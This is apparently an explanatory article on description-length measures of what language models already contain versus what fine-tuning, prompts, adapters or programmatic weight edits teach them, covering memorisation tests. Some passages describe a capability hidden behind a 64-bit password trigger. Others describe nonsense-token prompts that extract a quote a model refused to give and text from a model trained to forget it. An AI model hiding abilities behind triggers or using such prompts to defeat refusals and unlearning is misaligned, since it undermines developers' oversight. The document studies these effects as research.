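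In the example, each input is a string of bits, and the label is 0 or 1 depending on whether a hidden selection of those bits contains an even or odd number of ones. One representation gives the learner the raw string, and the other gives it only an unreliable copy of the label.

Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. With the noisy copy, each label takes about 0.47 bits, no matter how many there are. With the raw strings, a learner that solves the equations exactly needs 100 bits in total, one for each bit of the hidden selection, and then predicts every later label correctly. The noisy copy gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels. With 1,000 labels, the code takes 469 bits with the noisy copy and 100 bits with the raw strings.

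Whitney and colleagues fix this by choosing a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved, and counting only the loss above ε. They call the total surplus description length. Once the learner's loss reaches ε, more labels add nothing to this total. The tolerance serves the same purpose as the required score in task complexity.

In the 1,000-label example, a tolerance of 0.2 bits gives a surplus description length of 250 bits for the random start and 8 bits for the pretrained one. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the pretrained start's figure is 9 bits. The random start has used 350 bits without reaching that tolerance, so its surplus description length is unknown. Collecting more labels might settle it, but the network might never reach the tolerance.

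### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the chosen tolerance with the loss that the trained network actually reaches on held-out test examples. For n training examples,

excess description length = prequential code length − n × final test loss.

Developers can calculate this from one training run, however little data they have. Only the first pass through the data counts towards the code length, because later passes require no new labels from the sender. Training may continue for many more passes, and developers measure the test loss on the final network.

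This quantity is meant to measure how much generally useful information the network absorbed from the labels. Blier and Ollivier argued that the description of a trained network is somehow contained in its prequential code. Yang and colleagues point out that this is only a heuristic, because every bit in the code encodes a label rather than the weights. They study a related quantity, the regret, which subtracts the final network's loss on the training labels themselves from the code length. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the average regret is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights.

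Regret and excess description length can differ a lot. If the network that started from random weights goes on to memorise all 1,000 labels, its loss on them falls to about zero and its regret is close to 450 bits. If its test loss stays at 0.2, its excess description length is still 250 bits. The other 200 bits come from memorising details that don't help with new questions. Excess description length is therefore better for measuring a behaviour, while regret is better for measuring everything the network learned.

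#### When the result is negative

Donoway and colleagues prove that excess description length is never negative on average if each training step, on average, does not raise the loss on new data. This condition can fail if the steps are too large, or if training continues until the network memorises its data and does worse on new examples. Suppose a network already does a task well, so encoding 1,000 labels takes only 100 bits, but training damages this ability and raises the test loss to 0.3 bits per label. The excess description length is then 100 − 300 = −200 bits.

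A single measurement can also be negative by chance, and the chance variation is large for small datasets. Suppose the pretrained network in the example is right about 98.7% of the time, and gives the true answer that same probability when it is right. Its average loss is 0.1 bits, but its loss on each wrong answer is about 6.3 bits. The total for 1,000 labels then has a standard deviation of about 22 bits, and estimating the final loss from 1,000 test questions raises the combined standard deviation to about 32 bits. An excess description length of 9 bits therefore can't be distinguished from zero in one run, but one of 250 bits clearly can. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting this uncertainty, especially for small datasets.

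#### Dependence on training

Excess description length also depends on the training procedure. Suppose that with smaller training steps, the pretrained network needs 100 labels instead of 10 to reach its final loss. The code length rises from 109 to 190 bits and the excess description length from 9 to 90 bits, although the starting network is the same.

Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature, because some procedures do extract information more efficiently than others. That is reasonable for studying training, but the dependence causes error when measuring what a network already contains, because the aim is then to find the shortest description. A practical response is to try many procedures from each starting point and keep the shortest description. Telling the receiver which of 64 agreed procedures to use adds only 6 bits.

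### Simple models of learning

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to explain what raises or lowers the measure.

If the labels are random and independent of the questions, the network can't learn anything from them that helps with new examples. With k equally likely answers, each of the n labels and each test label takes log₂ k bits, so the excess description length is zero on average, however long training lasts. It is also near zero for a network that already performs the task perfectly, so interpreting it also requires knowing how much the loss fell.

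Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them answers "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" label has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it takes 10 bits to encode, and it identifies the rule. But the answer is nearly always "no", which rules out only one rule, so a label for this question provides only about 0.01 bits on average.

Donoway and colleagues go further and claim that a label's mutual information with the rule (how much the label reveals about the rule on average) can be large even when the label's entropy is small. This is a mistake, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a yes-or-no label can reveal at most one bit on average.

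Their main point still holds for language models, because an answer is usually longer than one yes or no. They note that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A single worked example shows which kind of answer is wanted. An answer of 20 tokens can easily contain the 10 bits needed to pick one of 1,024 ways of responding, provided the network can already respond in all of those ways.

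Rare inputs have the opposite effect. If a rule saves 1 bit on each question it applies to, but applies to only 1% of questions, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits. Over 1,000 questions, it changes the total by about 10 bits, less than the chance variation in the example above. A behaviour that appears on one input in 10,000 could be completely present or absent without noticeably changing the total. Researchers studying such a behaviour need to measure it on the inputs that trigger it.

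The answer format can also distort the result. If a network knows the answers but gives the words "yes" and "no" a combined probability of only 1 in 1,000, its first label takes about 10 extra bits to encode because the format is unfamiliar. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the network the format beforehand.

### Eliciting and teaching as data grow

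Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish eliciting a capability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. This matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to elicit a dangerous capability but not teach one.

Their model of teaching uses a task with K separate concepts. Each example covers one concept at random, and the network learns a concept after seeing it once. At first, each example teaches something new, but most test questions still concern concepts the network hasn't seen, so the final test loss is almost as high as the loss during training. As coverage grows, the final test loss falls and the excess description length per example rises. The excess per example falls again once most examples repeat known concepts.

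If learning a concept saves Δ bits per question, the excess description length after n examples is about

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and Δ = 1, the average saving is 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, peaks at 0.30 after about 179, and falls to 0.10 after 1,000. The total saving approaches 100 bits, one for each concept.

For eliciting, they predict that the excess description length per example falls from the start, because the first few examples provide nearly all the information and the rest are redundant. They also predict that the total excess will be small compared with the improvement in performance.

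The contrast depends partly on where the measurements start. The next table shows the measure for the 1,000-label example, assuming the loss on test questions always equals the loss on the next training label.

| Labels used | Excess bits per label, random start | Excess bits per label, pretrained start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
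| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.009 |

Both columns rise and then fall, but the pretrained network's column peaks at 10 labels. Someone whose smallest dataset had 10 labels would see only the fall. A falling curve therefore means that the network could learn whatever it lacked from fewer examples than the smallest dataset contained.

A random network could also produce a falling curve on a simple enough task, such as answering "yes" whenever one particular input is on. Distinguishing a capability the network contains from one that is just easy to learn requires running the same code from random weights.

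### Experiments on language models

Donoway and colleagues preview results from experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, the excess description length per token fell steadily as the amount of data grew in cases they classed as elicitation, but rose at first in cases they classed as teaching. When they shuffled the labels at random, the excess per token dropped to almost zero.

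The most informative experiment changed what a model knew beforehand. The experimenters first taught it a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured the target task. The curve changed from the teaching pattern to the eliciting one, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is better evidence than comparing tasks that researchers only assume a model does or doesn't know, because the experimenters knew the skill was present from having taught it.

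*Bits That Count* applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large fraction of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably well took orders of magnitude more information.

Both works also relate the bits absorbed to the number of trainable weights. LoRA, a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called an adapter. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters start to do worse than full training at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for eliciting, and at more than 1 bit for teaching.

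These thresholds are probably not simple storage limits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much a network can memorise by counting how many bits shorter its training sequences became, and found 3.95 bits per weight when all the weights could change. Eliciting absorbs far less, only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis of the thresholds is still an open question.

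*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* provides a rough check using something close to a two-part code. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. A receiver who has the pretrained model needs only the new weights and a short random seed that specifies which weights they replace to reproduce the improved model. At 16 bits each, 100 new weights take 1,600 bits to send and 10,000 take 160,000, plus the seed.

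### When training misses the behaviour

Both code lengths are only upper bounds, so the estimated saving can be too large if the learner does poorly from random weights, or too small if it does poorly from pretrained weights. In Whitney and colleagues' example, a learner that never found the hidden rule would need 1 bit per label, or 10,000 bits for 10,000 labels. A pretrained network that already implemented the rule would then seem to save almost 10,000 bits, even though the rule can be described in 100 bits.

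Poor learning from the pretrained network has the opposite effect and can make a present behaviour look absent. Suppose a network answers a set of questions well only when the input begins with a particular 64-bit password. Training on questions without the password may never activate this behaviour, so the network might have to learn the task again from the labels. If it learns no faster than a randomly initialised one, encoding the labels takes 450 bits from either starting network, so the estimated saving is zero.

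The sender could transmit the password first and then encode the labels with the network's predictions. If each label then takes 0.1 bits, the total is 64 bits for the password plus 100 for the labels, or 164 bits, and the saving is 286 bits. Labelled examples alone would never reveal this saving, because it depends on an instruction to the network that someone has to find.

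## Trained language models: how short a program unlocks a task

A program that loads a language model can bring out a behaviour by training the model on labelled examples, giving it a prompt or changing its weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs of all these kinds for three pretrained models and plotted the best score they could reach at each program length.

The models were SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. In most of the experiments, each model had completed only the first stage of its training, which for Olmo3 7B meant 5.93 trillion tokens of text. There were three tasks:

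- GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The score is the share of correct final answers.
- FLORES-200 is a translation benchmark, from which they used English to French. The score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words match a reference translation.
- IFEval is a set of requests with rules that software can check, such as explaining a concept without using commas. The score depends only on the rules, so a wrong explanation without commas counts as a success.

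### How the programs are built

One kind of program contains a compressed prompt, which it decompresses using the model and puts in front of every question. The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses the model's own predictions, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space. Some of the prompts consisted of as many worked examples as would fit in the memory of one 80-gigabyte processor. Others, in a style called URIAL, combined a hand-written explanation of the task with two examples.

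Another kind of program contains compressed training examples. It decompresses one batch, trains the model on it, and uses the improved model to decompress the next. This is the prequential code, but the program must contain the questions as well as the answers, because it has nothing else to train on. The number of examples ranged from 8 to 32,768, and some programs used the whole training set. The maths training set had 395,000 problems and solutions derived from GSM8K's own training problems. Compressed with SmolLM3, it took up about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per example. IFEval has no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues had a post-trained Olmo3 32B answer 15,000 prompts ten times each, and kept the 37,000 distinct answers that followed the rules.

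The remaining programs contain a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained in advance. Each program includes only the trained weights, at 16 bits each. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA learns how many weights each layer needs and how precise they must be, which can save bits. At the extreme, some programs contain a complete set of retrained weights.

Every total also includes the Python script that runs the model, but not the work of finding a good prompt or training an adapter.

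### Scores at each length

On GSM8K, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems with an empty prompt. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B's accuracy to 72.2%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43.

Both were probably prompt programs, because prompts did best at the shortest lengths. The script for a prompt program apparently takes 3,704 bits, which would leave 654 bits for the maths prompt and 288 for the translation prompt. 654 bits is about 82 characters of uncompressed text. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic or English, but it can show what a worked answer looks like and where to put the final number.

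Training on a subset of the examples did best at medium program lengths, and adapters did best at the longest, with some variation between models and tasks. This is partly because each method covers a limited range of lengths. Memory limits the length of a prompt, and even the smallest ordinary adapter has millions of parameters.

Lengthening the programs brought quickly diminishing returns. A program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of one ImageNet photograph, brought Olmo3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. That program is about 275 times as long as the 4,358-bit one, and with it the model solves an additional 6.2% of the problems. Much longer programs did hardly any better. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits.

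Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to shorten the programs by combining two methods. The combined program trained the model on a few batches, and a small set of learned multipliers determined how strongly each batch changed each layer. This didn't improve on the separate methods. They say it is unclear whether the existing programs are already close to the shortest possible or whether this combination didn't work.

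### Untrained, pretrained and post-trained networks

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then applied the same methods to untrained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B. With an untrained Olmo3 7B, the best scores any program reached were 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval. With the pretrained version, they were 67.6% and 68.5%.

An untrained network of the same design, given the same kinds of help, solved almost none of the problems, so the difference must come from the pretrained weights. Any claim that a trained network contains a behaviour needs this control, because the programs include thousands of worked problems, a training procedure and library code for a well-designed network. Without the control, we couldn't rule out that the examples taught the model to solve the problems and that pretraining had little to do with it.

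In the control, an untrained network can reach 26.6% on IFEval, presumably because gibberish can satisfy instructions such as avoiding commas. The same score from a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that it had already learned to follow instructions.

The control with an untrained network rules out that the tested programs contain the ability themselves, but it doesn't show how long a program from scratch would have to be. Access to the untrained network can shorten such a program by at most a few thousand bits, because the random weights come from a pseudorandom generator. But 1.1% is only the best score among the programs tested. A longer program could overwrite the random weights with those of a trained model and score just as well as that model.

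Post-training raised the scores further. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Post-training had a larger effect on program length. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed its score on either task.

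The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 50 billion bits. Storing 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about that many bits, so the program almost certainly contains a complete replacement for the model. Such a program does not use the pretrained weights when it runs, so it demonstrates no saving at that score. Pretraining no doubt made the replacement weights much easier to find, but description length does not measure that. The evidence that SmolLM3 contains this ability therefore comes from the shorter programs, which reached lower scores.

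### The dispute over superficial alignment

These results bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argued that this is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or questions that require combining two facts. On every task, accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples and didn't level off after the first few hundred.

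In Llama-3 models, formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. This is evidence against the claim that later training only teaches style.

Another of their experiments challenges the kind of evidence that first supported the hypothesis. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the thousand general-purpose examples from *LIMA* and another on a thousand GSM8K problems. The *LIMA* copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the *LIMA* copy's answers in 84.4% of cases. The original *LIMA* study relied mainly on people's preferences between answers, and people may share GPT-4o's bias towards a chatty style.

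Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also objects that performance doesn't level off after a little more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis needs a target score, since a few thousand bits may be enough for 72% on GSM8K while 95% takes many more.

That reply removes the apparent contradiction, but accepting it means accepting much of what the critics said. To reach their best scores, the pretrained models needed millions of additional bits, which post-training supplied. Whether post-training counts as superficial depends on the score someone needs.

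Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) proposed a different criterion in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. A language model's last layer converts its internal activations into a score for every possible next token. They froze everything before this layer and trained the layer to imitate a post-trained model. They classed whatever the new layer could reproduce as superficial, because the layer can change the choice of words without changing how the model processes the text. The changed words were mostly stylistic. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that this method did poorly on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, which suggested that post-training on such tasks is more than superficial.

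The trouble with this criterion is that it limits where a change may occur but not how much information the change may contain. An output layer may have a row of thousands of weights for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so writing out a new layer can take billions of bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared the method with their own programs and found that its programs were longer and scored worse. A small change in an earlier layer can have a larger effect with far fewer bits, and there is no obvious reason to call it less superficial.

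*BitDelta* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) compressed the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight, with little loss of performance. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight is 3 billion bits, while the whole GSM8K training set takes only 30 million. Anyone with the pretrained model can recreate a version fine-tuned on GSM8K from that training set and the training code, so one bit per weight can overstate the information that fine-tuning adds by a factor of a hundred.

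### What weakens the result

Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count library code, so the program lengths of a few thousand bits hold only for a machine that already has those libraries. This choice hardly affects the lengths of programs with millions of bits, or comparisons between models.

The fall in program length after post-training is harder to interpret because the developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. The post-trained models had therefore already learned from the kind of examples that the pretrained models could get only from the program. What they learned still counts as information in the weights, but the shorter programs are weak evidence that general post-training shortens programs for tasks it didn't cover. As a check, the paper plots the same comparison for translation and for judging whether one sentence follows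 from another, but the lengths it quotes come from GSM8K and IFEval.

The post-trained models had also gone through an intermediate stage of training, on 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 150 billion for Olmo3 7B. Some of the difference from the first-stage checkpoints could come from this stage.

The most important gap is that the length from scratch wasn't measured. The reported results do give an upper bound on it. The post-trained SmolLM3 solves 82.8% of GSM8K problems and its weights take about 48 billion bits, so a self-contained program of roughly that length can reach any lower score. Access to Olmo3 32B can therefore shorten the program needed to score 72.2% by at most about 48 billion bits, even though that model's weights take up 512 billion. The true saving could be much smaller, since nobody has ruled out a short self-contained program for GSM8K.

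Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest judging the risk of releasing a model's weights by how much the weights shorten the program needed for a dangerous task. If they shorten it only slightly, releasing them doesn't make the task much easier. But this also requires knowing how long the program would be without the weights.

### Very small adapters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found useful changes that are far smaller than an ordinary adapter. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

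W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the few directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and stay fixed, so a receiver can recreate them from a seed. Only the numbers v₁ to v_u need training. Every layer can share the same numbers, so a single number can change the whole model. By contrast, *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which reuses the method, reports that the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter on the same 7-billion-weight model has about 2.5 million trainable numbers.

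With 13 numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 91% of GSM8K problems. The numbers take 208 bits at 16 bits each, not counting the script and the seed. The next table gives scores for the same model after training on a harder set of maths problems. The average covers GSM8K, MATH500 and four other maths benchmarks.

| Numbers trained | Bits | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
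| 0 | 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million | 92.8% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 122 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen numbers produced about two-thirds of the average improvement gained by retraining every weight. Those numbers take up 208 bits, enough for 26 characters of text. That is too little to describe a method of solving competition problems, so nearly all of the method must already have been in the model.

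Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a post-trained model that could already solve most GSM8K problems, so the headline result is less dramatic than it looks. Morris and colleagues give its starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2%, a figure from earlier work, in another, so the 13 numbers improved it by either 15 points or about 3. Either way, the result fits the finding that post-trained models need only very short programs, but it is weak evidence about what the model learned from pretraining alone.

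Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that only the style had to change, for example towards longer answers with more steps. Larger models needed fewer numbers to get close to their best scores, and Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many as Llama models to reach the same performance. A Llama model barely improved with fewer than five numbers, and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Qwen models may have needed fewer because their pretraining data included similar problems. If so, the short edit might partly be bringing out remembered problems instead of a general ability to reason.

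The training method also made a large difference. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes its correct attempts more likely. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead, the model reached only 83%. They attribute this to the many details in a worked solution, such as its exact wording, that are irrelevant to correctness and that a tiny adapter has no room for. A reward for a correct answer provides at most one bit per attempt, so 7,500 problems with four attempts each and three passes through the set provide at most 90,000 bits.

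But both methods were used to set 13 numbers, and values that score 91% exist. Training on worked solutions scored lower because it failed to find such values, not because the model lacks anything. The adapters in the study by Vergara-Browne and colleagues were also trained on worked examples, so reinforcement learning might shorten some of their programs too.

### Edits that a program writes

A program can also change a network's weights without training. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that read a smaller network's weights and calculate new ones. Each program could run the network and measure its activations, but couldn't use gradient descent.

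One test used SCAN, an artificial language in which commands such as "walk twice" stand for sequences of actions. A small network was trained on every command except those that combine "jump" with other words, so "jump" appeared only on its own. The network got none of the combined commands right. Claude then received SCAN's grammar and some of the training commands, and wrote a program that changed 257 of the network's weights. After the change, the network got 99.8% of the combined commands right, and its performance on the training commands stayed the same.

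Of the 257 weights, 128 represent the input word "jump", and the program set these to the average of the weights for "walk", "look" and "run". The other 129 help the network choose the jump action as its output. Changing only the input weights had no effect on the score, and changing only the output weights brought it to 26.9%. With only the input change, the network produced "walk", "look" or "run" wherever a jump belonged. It was already treating "jump" as a verb and combining it correctly, but could not output the right action.

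The new weights would take 4,112 bits to write out at 16 bits each, but 128 of them are averages of numbers already in the network, so a line of code can replace about half of those bits. The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much information an edit contains. Ordinary training on commands generated from the grammar changed 152,718 weights to reach 99.6%, although the grammar is tiny.

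SCAN's grammar is so small that a few hundred characters of Python can interpret every command. Describing the behaviour from scratch therefore takes only a few thousand bits, which is the most the network can save, however short the edit is.

Experiments with image classifiers show the difference between an edit and its shortest description even more clearly. Li and colleagues had Claude write ten programs that made a classifier better at handling noisy or low-contrast photographs. When they ran these programs on five other networks of the same design, trained from different random weights, each program kept on average between 83% and 110% of its original improvement. Copying the changed weights directly into the other networks gave almost no improvement. Unlike the copied weights, the program describes the change in a form that applies to all of these networks.

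These networks are small, and it is not yet known whether the method works on large language models. Finding the programs also took some effort. Claude could test up to eight versions of each edit on examples it hadn't seen, and a session for these networks cost between $5 and $13.

### A behaviour or its ingredients

Before the edit, the SCAN network never carried out a command that combined "jump" with other words, although it had a representation of "jump" and a working method for combining verbs with words such as "twice". Arguably, the network contained only the parts of the behaviour, and the edit put them together.

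Conditional description length treats the presence of a behaviour as a matter of degree. A dictionary contains nearly all the words of *Hamlet*, but reproducing the play from it still requires specifying about 30,000 words in order. At around 10 bits per word, that takes 300,000 bits, so the dictionary is far from containing the play. The SCAN network needs much less added information. If a few hundred or a few thousand bits are enough to connect the ingredients a network already has, only that much information is missing.

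This measure can conflict with the everyday meaning of "present". The SCAN network scored 0.0% and would have kept doing so if nobody had changed it. The score with an empty program is the one to use for predicting what a network will do on its own. If the concern is what other people could make it do, how quickly the score rises as the program gets longer is more relevant.

A short edit also doesn't show which of the network's existing abilities the behaviour depends on. A good way to find out is to repeat the edit on a network that lacks one of them. For example, if a SCAN network had learned only single words, the same 257 changes would be very unlikely to make it carry out combined commands. The extra bits that network needed would measure how much the method for combining words had contributed.

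Li and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for noisy photographs. When Claude could examine the classifier's weights and outputs, its program produced a net improvement of 31.75 points. When Claude knew only the network's design and had the example images, the improvement was 10.78 points. Access to the trained network therefore mattered a great deal, though they ran only one session for each condition. But the correction itself was new. The program built it mainly in two neurons that had been doing almost nothing, and it worked equally well in two neurons chosen at random, so the neurons served more as spare capacity than as an existing part of the correction.

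Another of their edits changed a network that controlled a simulated robot. The robot could go to a named object but never picked anything up. Claude's program gave "pick up" the same internal representation as "go to", so the network could reuse its ability to navigate. It also turned some inactive neurons into a detector that triggers the pickup action when the right object is directly ahead. The robot's success rate at picking up objects rose from 0% to 98.4%. The network already contained most of this skill, but the program added the detector.

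Sometimes a task requires a fact that the network can't have learned in training. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the training data for Llama-3 8B ended. One was that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They then asked questions that build on the news. One question asked for the father of whoever sang Spotify's top song that year, without naming the singer. The model may well have learned from older text that Miley Cyrus's father is Billy Ray Cyrus, but the prompt has to supply the news about the song, which it can do in one sentence.

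Even with that sentence, the pretrained model answered only 34% of these questions correctly. A copy trained on about 2,700 questions about older facts, many of which required combining two facts, answered 71% correctly. The training questions contained none of the news, so they must have improved how the model uses facts. Both scores are consistent with the pretrained model lacking a reliable method for combining facts, or having one that the prompt didn't bring out. If a slightly longer prompt could raise the pretrained model's score to 71%, the model already had most of the method.

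## Recited text and repeated attempts: counting bits hidden in the request

A fair test has to count the bits in the prompt and in any choice among the model's outputs. A language model can recite Hamlet's "to be, or not to be" from its weights, but when it repeats a sentence that a user has just typed, the words come from the request. Similarly, someone who runs a model 1,000 times and keeps the one correct answer has supplied part of that answer by choosing it.

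### Memorised text

Recited text is the simplest behaviour to measure, because it is a single finite string, and any file compressor gives an upper bound on its description length without the model being tested. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, compared several compressors on recent fan fiction. The ordinary compressor zlib shrank the text by a factor of 2.34, and a code based on the predictions of Pythia-160M, a small language model that had not been trained on these stories, shrank it by a factor of 6.73. At these rates, a passage of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits as plain text, about 3,400 with zlib and about 1,200 with Pythia-160M.

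A saving measured against zlib includes everything the tested model has learned about English in general. For testing whether the model has memorised a particular passage, a better baseline is another language model that has never seen that passage.

A common test ignores these lengths. It gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models emit more memorised text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. A longer prompt may help to identify the passage, but it also narrows down what can plausibly follow, so it supplies more of the information needed to produce the continuation.

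#### Prompts shorter than the text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a test that takes the prompt's length into account. Their adversarial compression ratio is

number of tokens in the text ÷ number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly,

where the model always picks the most likely next token. They count a text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. To look for a short prompt, their program starts with five random tokens and changes them step by step to make the text more likely. After a success it tries again with one token fewer, and after a failure with five more. The prompts it finds are often nonsense.

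With Pythia-1.4B, 47% of a set of famous quotes passed the test, and the average ratio was 1.17. When the experimenters paraphrased the quotes, only 11% passed. Sentences from news articles published after the model's training never passed, and neither did strings of random tokens.

The result for news articles is useful evidence that the test doesn't flag ordinary English. The counting argument for short programs almost guaranteed the result for random strings. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself, whatever the model has learned.

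The ratio can also reveal text that a model no longer recites when asked. In one case, an instruction not to give famous quotes made Llama-2-7B-chat refuse, but a few nonsense tokens still made it produce a particular quote. In another, developers had trained a model to forget Harry Potter, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that short prompts could still elicit nearly as much of the text as before the training.

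The ratio can mislead because it counts tokens instead of bits. An arbitrary token from Pythia's vocabulary takes 15.6 bits to specify, while a token of ordinary English takes about 5 at the small model's compression rate. Suppose a 10-token nonsense prompt produces a 20-token quote of 80 characters. The ratio is 2, so the quote counts as memorised. But the prompt takes 156 bits, while the small language model could encode the quote in about 95 bits. zlib would need about 270 bits at its rate for longer texts, so the prompt is shorter than zlib's encoding but longer than the small model's.

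Schwarzschild and colleagues preferred tokens because courts and other non-specialists can understand them easily. They also tried a stricter threshold based on Smaz, a compressor designed for short strings, under which far fewer texts counted as memorised.

#### Memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, raise a different objection to prompt-based tests. A short prompt can make a model produce text it never memorised, such as the sum of two numbers. One Wikipedia sentence that passed the compression test describes the Burton as a historic apartment building in Indianapolis. A model that has seen hundreds of similar sentences might need only the building's name and the city to produce this one.

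They define memorisation as the saving, K(x) − K(x|M), where x is a text and M is the trained model. To separate memorised details from general knowledge, they add a reference model R that represents what anyone could learn about this kind of text. The part they call unintended memorisation is

K(x|R) − K(x|R, M),

or how many bits M saves for someone who already has R. For example, if the text is the question "What is 2^100?" followed by its 31-digit answer, a reference model that can do arithmetic already makes the answer cheap to encode. M gets no credit for it.

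In practice, they estimate these lengths from the probabilities that the models assign to the text. When both models are available, they use the higher of the two probabilities.

They first used random text to measure how much a model can memorise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write out and almost certainly had no shorter description. This gave them the description length without the model, which is usually unknown. Random text also has no patterns to generalise from, so any bits saved by using the model must come from memorisation. They trained models with GPT-2's design, ranging from about 100,000 to 20 million weights, on larger and larger sets of these strings.

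The total saving grew with the amount of data until it reached a ceiling. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings. Across the models, the ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. These are lower limits on what the networks could hold, because training may not find the best weights. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* later reported a similar figure.

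With ordinary web text, the models again memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. As the training set grew further, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. When the training set was large enough and contained no duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen passages, so a correct completion was not evidence of memorisation.

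In some cases, Morris and colleagues could tell quite reliably from a model's probabilities whether a passage had been in its training data, even though the model completed none of the passages correctly. The weights shortened the encoding of the training passages somewhat, but not enough for the model to recite them.

### What a prompt can carry

A long output from a short prompt isn't enough to show that the output was in the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of asking a model to count from 1 to 1,000. The prompt "count from 1 to 1000" takes 160 bits and the output is nearly 4,000 characters long, so the compression ratio is very high. But the Python program `print(*range(1,1001))` prints the same numbers and takes 168 bits, so the prompt is only 8 bits shorter than the program.

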